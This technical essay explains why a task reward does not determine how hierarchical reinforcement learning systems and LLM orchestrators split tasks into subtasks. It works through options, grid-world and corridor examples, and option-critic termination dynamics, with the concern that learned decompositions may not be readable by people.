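# Underdetermination of task decompositions by the reward signal

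## How reinforcement learning splits a task into subtasks

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned more. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, one part of the system splits the task into subtasks and another part carries them out. A decomposition is a particular way of splitting the task, including where each subtask begins and ends, what label it has and which component does the work. Two systems can use quite different decompositions and earn exactly the same reward. In that case the reward underdetermines the decomposition, meaning that it does not single out one of them.

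Suppose a robot is rewarded for reaching the far side of a building. A person would describe the trip as "reach the first door, then the second", but the robot's own subtasks may match nothing a person would name. One might end two metres past the first door, beside a stretch of blank wall, and the next might end halfway across the room behind the second door. If the robot takes the same route at the same speed under either division, it gets the same reward. But the robot's division makes it much harder for someone reading the list of subtasks to tell what it will do next.

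People seem to plan around bottlenecks. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* reports a 2014 experiment in which ten people made deliveries in a town with a bottleneck, a location that routes between the town's two halves had to pass through. On some trials they had to point out all the locations on the shortest route, in any order, and they showed a strong tendency to pick the bottleneck first. Neural networks may sometimes develop similar preferences. *Learning to Decompose*, from 2025, reports that humanlike preferences among subgoals, the states or conditions that subtasks are meant to reach, emerge in networks that learn to find their way through graphs. So we can't assume that learned subtasks will look alien. The question is whether the reward makes training favor the ones that look familiar.

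*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists interpretability among the possible benefits of hierarchy. It notes that an observer can learn very little from the forces at a robot's joints, but a person can follow and correct a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor". This works only if the decomposition is human-intelligible, meaning that a person can name the subtasks and then predict the behaviour from the names.

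### Reward, policy and return

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the basic setting as an agent that interacts with an external environment. At each time step, the agent is in some state, which in the simplest case contains everything that matters for what happens next. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns a reward (a single number, often zero) and a new state. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It can be a fixed choice for each state or a set of probabilities over the possible actions, and training changes it.

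In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) used a grid world with four rooms, which later researchers reused in their own experiments with subtasks. The rooms are arranged two by two, and a one-cell-wide doorway joins each pair of neighbouring rooms, making four in all. The state is the cell the agent occupies, and the actions are up, down, left and right. With probability 2/3 the agent moves in the intended direction, and with probability 1/3 it moves in one of the other three. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it was. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode (one complete attempt at the task), and zero otherwise.

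Training maximises the return, the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. From step $t$ onwards the return is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where each $R$ is a reward and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Sutton and colleagues set it to 0.9 in the four rooms. An agent that gets to the goal in ten moves then has a return of $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, and one that needs twenty moves has about 0.12. The discount is what makes a short route better than a long one here, since both end with the same +1. Because the moves are unreliable, the same policy can do well in one episode and badly in the next, so training aims at the expected return, the average over all the ways an episode might go. The expected return from a given state is that state's value.

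The formula has no term for rooms or doorways. They affect the return only through the number of moves it takes to get around the walls.

### Options, and who picks them

Researchers usually formalize a subtask as an option, which Sutton and colleagues define by three parts: a set of states in which the option may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives the probability of ending in each state. For example, an option for opening a door may start only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. Single actions are also options, ones that always stop after one step.

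The three researchers wrote eight options by hand for the four rooms, two for each room, with each option leading to one of the room's two doorways. An option can start anywhere in its room or in the room's other doorway. Its policy follows a shortest path to the target doorway while avoiding the other one, and it stops as soon as the agent leaves the room. The doorways count as outside the room.

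A second policy, one level up, chooses among the options. We can call it the manager, and the policy that carries out the subtask the worker. In the most common arrangement, call-and-return execution, the manager looks at the current state and picks an option that may start there. The worker then chooses every move until the stopping rule fires, and the manager can pick again only after that. Suppose the agent starts in the upper-left room and the goal is the doorway between the upper-right and lower-right rooms. The manager picks the option that leads to the right-hand doorway. The worker makes perhaps a dozen moves, including slips, and the option stops in the doorway. The manager then picks the upper-right room's option for the lower doorway, the worker goes there, and the episode ends. The manager has made two decisions, whereas a policy without options would have made one for every move.

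(Call-and-return is not compulsory. Sutton and colleagues also let the agent drop an option halfway when another choice has a higher value, and they prove that this improves on seeing every option through.)

Whatever the manager and the workers do between them, the environment receives only a sequence of single moves. Sutton and colleagues call the step-by-step behaviour that results the flat policy, and they define the value of a manager's policy $\mu$ as the value of the flat policy it produces:

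$$V^{\mu}(s) = V^{\text{flat}(\mu)}(s)$$

The flat policy needs some memory of which option is running. For example, a robot arm in the same position may have to move down if it is picking up a cup and let go if it is putting the cup down.

Options are still carried out as single moves, so their main benefit is speed. Sutton and colleagues had a program compute the value of every cell in repeated rounds, with the goal in a doorway. With single moves only, correct values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round, and after two rounds most of the grid still had none. With the doorway options, two rounds were enough for every cell. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not solve the task, since all of them lead to doorways. In a learning experiment with the same goal, an agent that had only these options started out faster than one with single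 moves but ended up worse than the others, because it could reach the goal only by chance while moving between doorways. Giving it the four single moves as well removed the problem.

The return rules out decompositions that prevent the best behaviour, because they reduce the reward and training can detect the reduction. It leaves open only the choice among the remaining decompositions, which allow equally good behaviour.

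### Managers that set targets

A list of options is one way to connect the two levels. The alternative is a goal-conditioned worker, a single policy that takes both the state and a target as input. The manager sets the target, and the worker gets its own reward for approaching it. This idea and the terms manager and worker date back to feudal reinforcement learning, introduced in 1993. As Klissarov and colleagues describe it, the manager learns from the environment's reward and sets subgoals without specifying how to reach them, while the worker learns from the reward for reaching them.

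How the system measures "approaching" varies. In a method of 2018 called HIRO the target is a displacement, the change that the manager wants in the state, and the worker's reward is minus the distance between the desired state and the one that it actually reaches:

$$r^{\text{worker}} = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

Here $s_t$ is the state before the worker's move, $g_t$ is the target and $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the move. If the agent is in the third column of a grid and the target is "five columns to the right", a step to the right leaves it four columns short, for a reward of −4, and a step to the left leaves it six columns short, for a reward of −6. The worker can learn from these rewards long before the agent first reaches the goal of the whole task. FeUdal Networks (2017) instead rewarded the worker for moving in the direction the manager had set. That direction was in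 a feature space the system had learned, where no axis has to correspond to left or right.

A target of this kind is in effect an option. It can usually start in any state, follows the worker's policy for that target, and ends when the agent reaches the target or after a fixed number of steps. The main difference is that the manager no longer has to choose from a short list.

### Where the subtasks come from

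So far the subtasks in the four rooms have come from people, who are the oldest source of subtasks. A designer writes them down, and the agent learns the rest through training. In Hierarchies of Abstract Machines (1997), the designer supplies a partial program with some choices left open. The program might require the agent to carry an object to a door once it has picked one up, but let it learn which object to take. In MAXQ (1998), the designer supplies a complete hierarchy of subtasks, and the agent learns how to do each of them. Such subtasks are easy to understand because a person chose and named them. However, someone has to do this for every new task, and may choose poorly. Klissarov and colleagues note that a badly matched decomposition can slow learning down or exclude the best behaviour.

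Another source is a separate criterion for a good subtask, which a program can compute without a person specifying the subtasks. Several of these criteria identify bottlenecks. One, betweenness, scores each state by how often it lies on the shortest paths between other states, and in the four rooms the doorways score high. A person would have put the subgoals there too, but the choice of criterion already reflected that person's idea of a good subgoal. Other criteria depend less on such ideas. A method called Diversity Is All You Need trains a second network to predict, from the states the agent visits, which of its skills is running, and rewards each skill for being easy to predict. The resulting skills differ enough for a network to tell them apart, but a person may not be able to name any of them.

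The remaining possibility is to learn the subtasks from the task reward alone. No subtask has its own objective, and a single return trains the manager's choices, the workers' policies and the stopping rules together, as in the option-critic method of 2017. The advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which subtasks are good. The underdetermination argument concerns this case. In the other cases a designer or a criterion picks the decomposition, but here the training objective contains only the return, so two decompositions that earn the same return score equally well on it.

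Feudal systems learn only part of their decomposition from the task reward. Klissarov and colleagues group them with the methods that learn from the environment's reward, which is right for the manager, since it learns from the task reward which targets to set. But a researcher writes the formula for the worker's reward and chooses what a target can be, such as a displacement or a direction. The argument therefore applies to the manager's choice of targets and applies less to the rest.

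### The language-model version

Language models can fill both roles. An orchestrator takes the manager's place and writes a subtask as text. A subagent, which may be a copy of the same model or a different one, works on the subtask and returns an answer. After some number of rounds, the orchestrator submits a final answer, which is scored. *AOrchestra* (2026) formalizes delegation as a tool call, and its orchestrator can also act in the environment itself or finish. In *SwarmBench* (2026), the orchestrator also chooses each subagent's role, model and tools, so the decomposition includes who does the work as well as what the work is. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists five decisions that an orchestrator might learn, which are when to create a subagent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results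 and when to stop. This arrangement closely resembles options. The subtask's text takes the place of the option's label, the subagent's work is the option's policy, and the option stops when the subagent reports back. The reward can be as sparse as the +1 in the four rooms. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), it comes only once, at the end of the task, when several subagents may have taken dozens of steps each. A reward computed from the final result alone is called an outcome reward, though systems that train orchestrators may add other terms to it, as Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) does for part of training.

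## Why one reward fits many decompositions

The underdetermination argument has four steps:

1. The reward depends only on behaviour, meaning the states the system passes through and the actions it takes.
2. Many decompositions produce the same best behaviour.
3. Nothing else in training favours the decompositions that a person would understand.
4. So training does not select for human-intelligible decompositions.

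The first step holds by definition for the task rewards described so far, which are functions of states and actions. It fails if a designer adds a reward for the subtasks, such as the one HIRO gives the worker for approaching its target. The second step is mathematical. The third is an empirical claim about everything else in training, including the starting weights, the network's architecture, how the system explores, any earlier training on human text and any cost of running the hierarchy. It is the easiest step to challenge, because one counterexample would refute it. The conclusion still allows training to end with a decomposition that people understand, but something other than the reward, possibly luck, must then have led to it.

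### Equal behaviour, equal return

We write $H$ for the whole hierarchy, including the manager, the workers and the stopping rules. Running $H$ produces a trajectory $\xi$, the sequence of states and actions $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) write the return as $G(\xi)$, since the discounted rewards depend only on the trajectory.

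A full log of the hierarchy would contain more than the trajectory. It would also list which option was running at each step and when each one stopped. Call that list $z$. Both the trajectory and the list depend partly on chance, so the expected return is an average over all the pairs that might occur:

$$J(H) = \sum_{\xi} \sum_{z} P_H(\xi, z)\, G(\xi) = \sum_{\xi} G(\xi) \sum_{z} P_H(\xi, z) = \sum_{\xi} P_H(\xi)\, G(\xi)$$

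$G(\xi)$ is the same for every $z$, so we can take it out of the inner sum. What remains there is the total probability of the trajectory, with all the ways of dividing it into subtasks added together. If two hierarchies give every trajectory the same probability, they therefore have the same expected return, however different their lists of subtasks are. (With continuous states, integrals replace the sums.)

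Because the list is not part of the trajectory, anyone who needs it has to save it separately. *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation* (2026) compares ways of estimating a hierarchical policy's value from logged data. One of the methods requires a record of which option was running and when it ended, so the researchers saved this at every step along with the usual data.

The derivation assumes only that $G$ is a function of the trajectory, so it also holds for more elaborate ways of scoring trajectories. For example, if people rate a robot's trips from videos, two hierarchies that produce the same trips equally often will get the same average rating. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two reward functions agree on some quantity, they also agree on everything that can be computed from it. The same reasoning works for hierarchies and trajectories. But if the raters also read the robot's list of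 subtasks, their ratings may depend on $z$, and the first step of the argument no longer holds.

In a worked example from Dietterich (2000), *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, a taxi in a small grid has to fetch a passenger and deliver them. Each action gives a reward of −1, and a delivery adds 20. The taxi needs one move to reach the passenger, one action to pick them up, seven moves to reach the destination and one action to let them out, so the total reward is 20 − 10 = 10. Dietterich's subtask "Get" ends with the pickup and contributes −2, while the rest of the trip contributes 12. If "Get" ended one move later, on the way to the destination, it would contribute −3 and the rest 13, so the total would still be 10.

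Each hierarchy has only one flat policy, but someone who has only that policy can't infer which hierarchy produced it, because many hierarchies would produce the same policy.

### Cuts, labels and the division of work

An agent starts in the leftmost cell of a seven-cell corridor and gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the last cell. The only optimal behaviour is to move right six times. The discount factor is 0.9, and a reward on the first move is not discounted. The reward on the sixth move is therefore discounted five times, which gives a return of $0.9^5$, or about 0.59.

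Decompositions of this trip can differ in where they cut it. The six moves have five gaps between them, and each gap either has a cut or doesn't, so there are $2^5 = 32$ ways to cut the corridor. Two of these are degenerate hierarchies, one with a single subtask covering the whole task and the other with a separate subtask for every step. Ten of the 32 have two cuts and so split the corridor into three subtasks. If there are doorways after the second and fourth moves, a person would probably cut at both, and only one of the ten does that.

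The labels can vary as well. If the manager has three labels, A, B and C, and uses each of them once, it can assign them to the three subtasks in six orders, so the ten ways of cutting become 60 hierarchies. All 60 have a return of 0.59, and 6 of them cut at the two doorways. If the labels are words, such as "first room", "second room" and "third room", only one of the 60 has the cuts at the doorways and the right word on every subtask. A hierarchy that uses "third room" for the first two moves has the same return, since a label's meaning depends only on how the manager and the worker both use it.

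Researchers meet the same problem when they train a system to infer actions from observations alone. The system assigns a code to the change between two observations. In *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026), the numbering of the codes is arbitrary, so swapping two numbers throughout changes nothing, and a single code need not match a single real action. The paper mentions theoretical results that would recover the underlying factors, except for their order and the scale of each, under much stronger assumptions, but it doesn't claim this for its own method. Even then, a person would have to find out what each code stands for.

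The remaining freedom is how the manager and the worker share the work. In the corridor, the manager could name a destination each time and leave only the walking to the worker. Or it could send the same signal every time while the worker keeps track of its own position and decides when to stop. The difference matters more where the behaviour includes a choice. Suppose an agent comes to a junction where both ways are equally long, and it goes left half the time and right half the time. If each option lasts a single move here, the probability of an action is

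$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{\omega} \mu(\omega \mid s)\, \pi_{\omega}(a \mid s)$$

where $\mu$ is the manager's policy and $\pi_\omega$ is the policy of option $\omega$. One solution is a manager that tosses a coin between an option that always goes left and one that always goes right. Another is a manager that tosses a coin between two unreliable options, one that goes left 80% of the time and one that goes left 20% of the time. (Half of 80% plus half of 20% is again 50%.) A third is a manager that always picks the same option and leaves the coin toss to the worker. The agent's behaviour is the same in all three cases, but the chosen option predicts the next move perfectly in the first, fairly well in the second and not at all in the third. No relabelling turns one of these into another.

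*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proves a closely related result. Its learner sees only the observations from one demonstrator, and must infer both how often the demonstrator takes each action and what each action does. The paper shows that in general several combinations fit equally well, and that they can differ by more than the names of the actions. The equation has the same form as the one for hierarchies, with actions in place of options, though the theorem itself isn't about hierarchies. The paper also shows that if the learner knows which of several demonstrators it is watching, and they choose actions differently, then under some further conditions only the action labels remain undetermined, and a small amount of labelled data determines those.

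In a table comparing options with feudal systems, Murphy writes that each option has a nameable skill, whereas subgoals may be more abstract. That is a fair description of options that a person wrote, but it is less reliable for learned options. The option that covers the second, third and fourth moves of the corridor can be described, but a person would be unlikely to guess that description from its label.

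The starting weights and the learning dynamics determine which of the 60 hierarchies training reaches, and they may heavily favour a few. For example, the gradient that adjusts the stopping rules may push cuts together or remove them. So although six of the 60 hierarchies cut at the doorways, training doesn't necessarily have a 10% chance of finding one of them.

*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) shows that equivalent task structures can differ in how easy they are to learn. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks how much of a task the agent has completed, and one machine can call another as a subroutine. The paper proves that every hierarchy of such machines has a flat equivalent, but the flat version can be exponentially larger. Learning a hierarchy can take a few seconds, while learning its flat equivalent is often infeasible.

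The choice among equally good solutions is sometimes arbitrary. Dietterich faced this problem when he proved that his learning algorithm converges. A subtask may have several policies that are equally good by its own standard but leave the agent in different places, which changes the problem that the level above has to solve. To get a unique result, he puts the actions in a fixed order, for instance by numbering them from left to right in the diagram of the hierarchy, and the algorithm breaks every tie in favour of the lowest number. One solution then has all of the probability, regardless of whether a person would understand it.

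### Goals that are vectors

A manager may also send a vector instead of one of a few labels. Let the manager compute a goal $g = \mu(s)$, and let the worker take action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s, g)$. Now choose any invertible transformation $T$ of the goals, such as a rotation, and build a second hierarchy in which the manager applies $T$ and the worker undoes it:

$$\mu'(s) = T(\mu(s)), \qquad \pi'(a \mid s, g) = \pi(a \mid s, T^{-1}(g))$$

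In any state, the second hierarchy then acts as the first one does:

$$\pi'(a \mid s, \mu'(s)) = \pi(a \mid s, T^{-1}(T(\mu(s)))) = \pi(a \mid s, \mu(s))$$

If the two hierarchies take the same actions with the same probabilities in every state, they have the same distribution over trajectories and therefore the same expected return. (It makes no difference if the manager draws its goals at random, because we can apply $T$ to whichever goal it draws.)

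Suppose the manager sends $(5, 0)$, where the first number counts columns to the right and the second counts rows upwards. After a quarter turn it sends $(0, 5)$. Someone who still reads the vector the old way will expect the agent to go up five rows, but it goes five columns to the right, as before.

There is such a rotation for every angle $\theta$, so we get a continuous family of hierarchies $H_\theta$ along which the return is flat:

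$$\frac{d}{d\theta} J(H_\theta) = 0$$

Gradient ascent moves the system's weights in the direction in which the return rises fastest. That direction has no component along the family, so the return alone never steers training towards the angle at which a person could read the goals. The networks must be able to represent the transformed versions, but for a rotation this only requires multiplying the last layer of the manager's network by $T$ and the first layer of the worker's by $T^{-1}$.

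Some common additions to training break the tie, though less thoroughly than one might expect:

- A penalty on the norm (the length) of the goal vectors favours transformations that shrink them. A rotation leaves every length as it was.
- Noise on the goals, added before they reach the worker, makes it useful to spread the goals further apart. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, rotations still make no difference.
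- An entropy bonus rewards the manager for choosing less predictable goals. A linear transformation adds $\log \lvert \det T \rvert$ to the entropy of a continuous distribution, so stretching the goals increases the bonus. For a rotation the determinant is 1, and the added term is zero.

So all three can fix the scale of the goals without fixing their direction. To fix the direction, training needs a term that connects the axes of the goal space to something outside it. HIRO's worker reward does this by comparing the goal with the agent's actual change of state. The reward in FeUdal Networks does this only partly, because it measures direction in learned features, and rotating the features and goals together leaves the angles between them unchanged.

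Work on identifiability, the question of when data are enough to recover hidden factors, allows for this kind of ambiguity. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the standard definition, under which factors are identifiable if they can be recovered up to a simple transformation such as a linear map. Because rotations are linear maps, a system could meet this definition and still leave someone reading its goal vectors unsure which way the axes point. Meeting even this definition requires further assumptions when the data depend nonlinearly on the factors.

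### Hierarchies that lose return

The second step of the argument doesn't cover decompositions that prevent the best behaviour. The doorway options prevented it when they were used alone and the goal was in the middle of a room.

Dietterich distinguishes two standards of optimality for when a designer has fixed the hierarchy. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it has the highest return of any policy the hierarchy allows. It is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. The second standard is weaker because the best policy for a subtask can still lower the return of the overall task.

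His example is a robot that has to get from a room on the left to a goal in a room on the right, with a reward of −1 per move. The left room has two exits. The goal is two moves from the upper exit and six from the lower one. The designer defines a subtask called "Exit", which ends when the robot leaves the left room by either exit, and doesn't reward one exit more than the other. The best policy for this subtask is to take the nearer exit. Suppose the robot is four moves from the upper exit and three from the lower one. It leaves by the lower exit, and the whole trip takes 3 + 6 = 9 moves, although the upper exit would have taken 4 + 2 = 6. The result is recursively optimal, but it isn't hierarchically optimal, because the hierarchy allows the better route. Dietterich shows that the problem disappears if the designer gives the subtask an extra reward of −2 for ending at the upper exit and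 −6 for ending at the lower one, but the designer has to know those values.

A slightly worse subtask definition produces much worse behavior. Dietterich lets the robot move left as well, and defines the right-hand room's subtask in the same natural way, so that it ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most cells, an exit is now closer than the goal, so the robot moves back and forth between the two rooms forever.

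Murphy notes that feudal systems may also perform worse than the best flat policy because each level learns from its own local goals, whereas options can match that policy.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, compare call-and-return execution, which they call semi-Markov, with Markov execution, in which the manager chooses again at every move, even while a subtask is still running. Their example is a corridor that runs around a solid block. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the manager can only set targets exactly five moves away. The agent starts on the bottom side, four cells from the left-hand corner, and the goal is at the top of the left side.

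The manager first sets a target just past the bottom left corner. When the agent reaches the corner, there is a 50% chance that it jumps two cells up the left side. The trip takes 12 moves without the jump and could take 10 with it. But the jump carries the agent past its target, and the subtask can't end until the agent gets there, so the worker walks back a cell and the trip still takes 12 moves. If the manager can choose again after the jump, it sets a target further ahead and the agent arrives in 10 moves, which lowers the average to 11.

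The other way round the block offers a bigger shortcut. An agent in the bottom right corner has a 50% chance of jumping to the top of the right side, five moves from the goal. The best policy under Markov execution goes to that corner, steps out and back in if the jump fails, and takes 8 moves on average. With call-and-return execution, the same manager needs 14, because its target is halfway up the right side and an agent that has jumped to the top has to walk four cells back down.

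| Manager trained for | Call-and-return | New choice at every move |
|---|---|---|
| Call-and-return | −12 | −11 |
| New choice at every move | −14 | −8 |

The table gives the expected returns in this example. For two-level hierarchies, Liu and Jing prove that if a manager is optimal for call-and-return execution and the other policies stay fixed, letting the manager choose again at every move never lowers the return. The result doesn't hold for all deeper hierarchies. The lower levels may have rewards of their own, and Liu and Jing give a counterexample in which interrupting those levels makes things worse.

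The size of the loss depends on the environment. In one experiment, the two researchers used a simulated ant-like robot with goal-conditioned workers and changed only how they executed the trained policies. Letting the manager choose again at every move raised the success rate from 49% to 72% in an environment with random events, but only from 92% to 94% in the ordinary version.

The loss in the corridor around the block arises because the worker has its own target. A worker that learns only from the task's return gains nothing by walking back to a cell it has jumped over, because walking on earns more. In practice, learned options are imperfect and can also cause some loss. Liu and Jing also tested option-critic, which trains everything on the task reward. They used a version of the four rooms where a third of the moves went to a random neighbouring cell. With four options, choosing again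 at every move reduced the average from about 49 steps to 42, although results varied widely between the ten policies.

These losses limit the second step but do not refute it. In the simple corridor, all 60 hierarchies still allow the best behaviour. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that hierarchies of any fixed depth can represent near-optimal behaviour, under certain assumptions about how they group states and which options they contain. In one respect, Markov execution even allows more hierarchies to fit the reward. The manager chooses again at every move, so the stopping rules no longer affect what the trained system does, and an awkwardly placed cut does not lower the reward.

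### Two problems that look similar

The underdetermination of decompositions is easy to confuse with a familiar fact in reinforcement learning, that a single reward may have several optimal policies. In an open room, for example, an agent may go right and then up, or up and then right, and arrive equally fast. An observer can tell these behaviours apart, and a designer who prefers one can add a reward for it. In the corridor, by contrast, all 60 hierarchies follow the only optimal policy, so watching the agent can't distinguish them, and neither can any reward for behaviour.

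There is also a converse problem, in which the behaviour is known and the reward is not. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what an agent is pursuing from what it does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the difficulty back to the paper that introduced the problem in 2000, which already acknowledged that many rewards fit the same behaviour. The best-known reason is potential-based shaping. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, with zero for states that end the episode, and change the reward to

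$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When we add up the discounted rewards of an episode, the potentials of later states cancel because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $\Phi(s_0)$ is the potential of the starting state. The return of every trajectory from that state therefore changes by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same. Skalse and colleagues describe exactly which changes to a reward preserve its optimal policies, including potential-based shaping.

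*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives an example in which the states fall into two groups and every move leads from one group to the other. Adding $c$ to the reward in one group and subtracting $c/\gamma$ in the other does not change the optimal strategy. The corridor's odd and even cells are two such groups, provided that every move takes the agent to a neighbouring cell. With $c = 0.9$, the agent gets an extra 0.9 on its first, third and fifth moves and loses 1 on its second, fourth and sixth. Each loss comes one step after a gain, so with discounting the two cancel exactly and the return is still 0.59. Someone who had only watched the agent walk to the end of the corridor could not rule out this reward.

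In the underdetermination argument, by contrast, the designer knows the reward and can watch the behaviour, but the decomposition still remains open. What Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity tolerance is useful for both problems. Several rewards may fit the data, but this often doesn't matter because they would all lead to the same result in the application at hand. Whether an open decomposition matters also depends on the application, since it affects someone who relies on the list of subtasks but not someone who only wants the robot to arrive.

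Whether two rewards or two hierarchies are equivalent also depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues show that two rewards can be interchangeable in the training environment but lead to very different behaviour in one with different dynamics. Hierarchies can also match in one environment and differ in another. In the training corridor, "walk to the next doorway" and "walk two cells" produce the same movements. If the first doorway were one cell further to the right, an agent with the first subtask would stop in the doorway, and an agent with the second would stop just before it. Training in many different corridors could therefore distinguish hierarchies that behave identically in a single corridor.

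### No pressure towards intelligibility, or pressure against it

The conclusion is that the reward doesn't push training towards decompositions that people understand. The four steps don't support the stronger claim that the reward pushes training away from such decompositions. In the corridor, the hierarchies that split the task at the doorways earn exactly as much reward as the others.

Training the same system many times from different starting weights could help distinguish the two claims. If there is no pressure for or against readable decompositions, the decompositions may well vary from run to run, and some may be readable. If there is pressure against readable decompositions, they should be rare in every batch of runs and become rarer with longer training. A strong bias from the architecture or the learning rule could make this test less conclusive, because it might produce the same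 decomposition every time even if others would earn the same return.

The remedy also depends on whether the hierarchies are tied. If all 60 are tied, a tiny bonus for cutting at a doorway puts the six doorway hierarchies ahead without lowering the agent's return on the task. If each decision by the manager instead carries a penalty of 0.01, a hierarchy with one subtask has a return of about 0.580, and one with three subtasks that start at the doorways has about 0.566. The penalty therefore works against the readable division, and the bonus would have to be worth more than about 0.014 to overcome it. Other tie-breakers, such as the reuse of subtasks across many tasks, may favour readable decompositions.

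Lost return doesn't always mean that the reward favors less intelligible subtasks. In Dietterich's example, the clear subtask "leave the room" can add up to three moves when the robot starts from a badly placed cell, but "leave by the upper exit" is just as clear and adds none.

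## What happens to subtasks when only the return is trained

The second step of the argument, that many decompositions produce the same best behaviour, identifies which hierarchies are tied but not what training does with a tie. Option-critic is a useful case because it learns its subtasks, called options, from the task reward alone. In *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016), the designer chooses only the number of options. Any option may start in any state, so an option here consists of a policy and a stopping rule.

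### What stopping is worth

Let $\beta_\omega(s)$ be the probability that option $\omega$ stops when the agent reaches state $s$. $Q(s, \omega)$ is the expected return if the agent carries on with $\omega$, and $V(s)$ is the expected return if the manager chooses again. An agent that arrives in $s'$ with $\omega$ running then has the expected return

$$U(\omega, s') = (1 - \beta_\omega(s'))\, Q(s', \omega) + \beta_\omega(s')\, V(s')$$

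which Bacon and colleagues call the value upon arrival. The difference between carrying on and choosing again is the advantage, $A(s', \omega) = Q(s', \omega) - V(s')$. If the stopping rules have parameters $\vartheta$, the gradient of the return with respect to them is

$$-\sum_{s', \omega} \mu(s', \omega)\, \frac{\partial \beta_\omega(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\, A(s', \omega)$$

The weight $\mu(s', \omega)$ reflects how often the agent arrives in $s'$ with $\omega$ running, with later arrivals counting for less. Training makes the option more likely to stop in $s'$ when continuing is worse than choosing again, which makes the advantage negative, and less likely to stop when continuing is better. When the two are worth the same, the advantage is zero and that state adds nothing to the gradient.

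Suppose every option moves right in every cell of the seven-cell corridor. An agent that arrives in the third cell has four moves left, so its return from there is $0.9^3$, or 0.729, whether or not it switches options. If the option stops there 10% of the time, the value on arrival is 0.9 × 0.729 + 0.1 × 0.729 = 0.729, and the value is the same if it stops 90% of the time. This holds in every other cell too, so the gradient of the return with respect to every stopping rule is zero. Training on the exact return would therefore leave the cuts where the starting weights put them.

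Training on the return can sometimes determine where a subtask ends. Suppose option A stands still in the sixth cell, while option B still moves right everywhere. An agent that reaches the sixth cell can get a return of 1 by switching to B. If A ends there half the time, continuing with A is worth only about 0.82, so the advantage of continuing is about −0.18 and training raises the chance that A ends. Training also raises that chance in the earlier cells, because an earlier switch would avoid the same loss. Once A reliably ends in the sixth cell, the advantages in the earlier cells return to zero. Maximizing the return therefore requires A to end by the sixth cell, where its policy fails, but the return is the same whether or not A ends at an earlier doorway.

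### Why options shrink or take over

In practice, training usually breaks a tie, and the result depends on how we compute $V$. In Bacon and colleagues' derivation, $V$ is an average over the manager's choices. Suppose two options are worth 0.70 and 0.60, and the manager picks each half the time. Then $V$ is 0.65 and the advantages are +0.05 and −0.05, so training lengthens the better option and shortens the other.

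But if the manager simply picks the best option, $V$ is the maximum over the options and

$$A(s, \omega) = Q(s, \omega) - \max_{\omega'} Q(s, \omega') \le 0$$

The two advantages are now 0 and −0.10. If each option has a separate stopping probability for every state, an update can only raise that probability or leave it unchanged.

This matters because an agent has only estimates of these values. Suppose A and B are both worth 0.70, but the agent estimates A at 0.71 and B at 0.69. If B is running, its advantage is −0.02 and its chance of stopping goes up. If the errors later reverse while A is running, A's chance of stopping goes up. The errors average out, but the updates don't, because they all raise the chance of stopping. In *The Termination Critic*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point to such noise as part of the reason options in option-critic tend to shrink to single actions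 late in training.

Bacon and colleagues also noticed that options shrink, and said this was to be expected because single actions are enough to solve any task of this type. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) gives the same reason. This explains why options can shrink without lowering the return, but longer options are just as good in the corridor, so the one-sided advantage is needed to explain why options shrink instead of growing.

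As a remedy, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage when they trained agents on Atari games. An option whose value is within 0.01 of the best option's then has a positive advantage, so training lengthens it. (Later researchers turned this margin into a deliberation cost, a penalty for switching options.) But if all options are tied in every state, every advantage becomes +0.01, and training pushes whichever option is running towards never stopping, which is the other degenerate hierarchy.

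Researchers have observed both kinds of degenerate options. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) shows a path on which the agent used the same option in every state, and attributes this to badly chosen training settings. Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic*, describe how one option can take over when the stopping rule drops whichever option currently looks worse before the agent has explored it properly, so that only the leading option improves. In their simulated locomotion tasks with two options, the agent soon relied mostly on one. Klissarov and colleagues still list avoiding degenerate options as an open research problem.

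The learning rule therefore selects among hierarchies that earn the same return, which affects the third step of the argument. It favours hierarchies whose list of subtasks gives a reader almost no information.

### Stops near doorways

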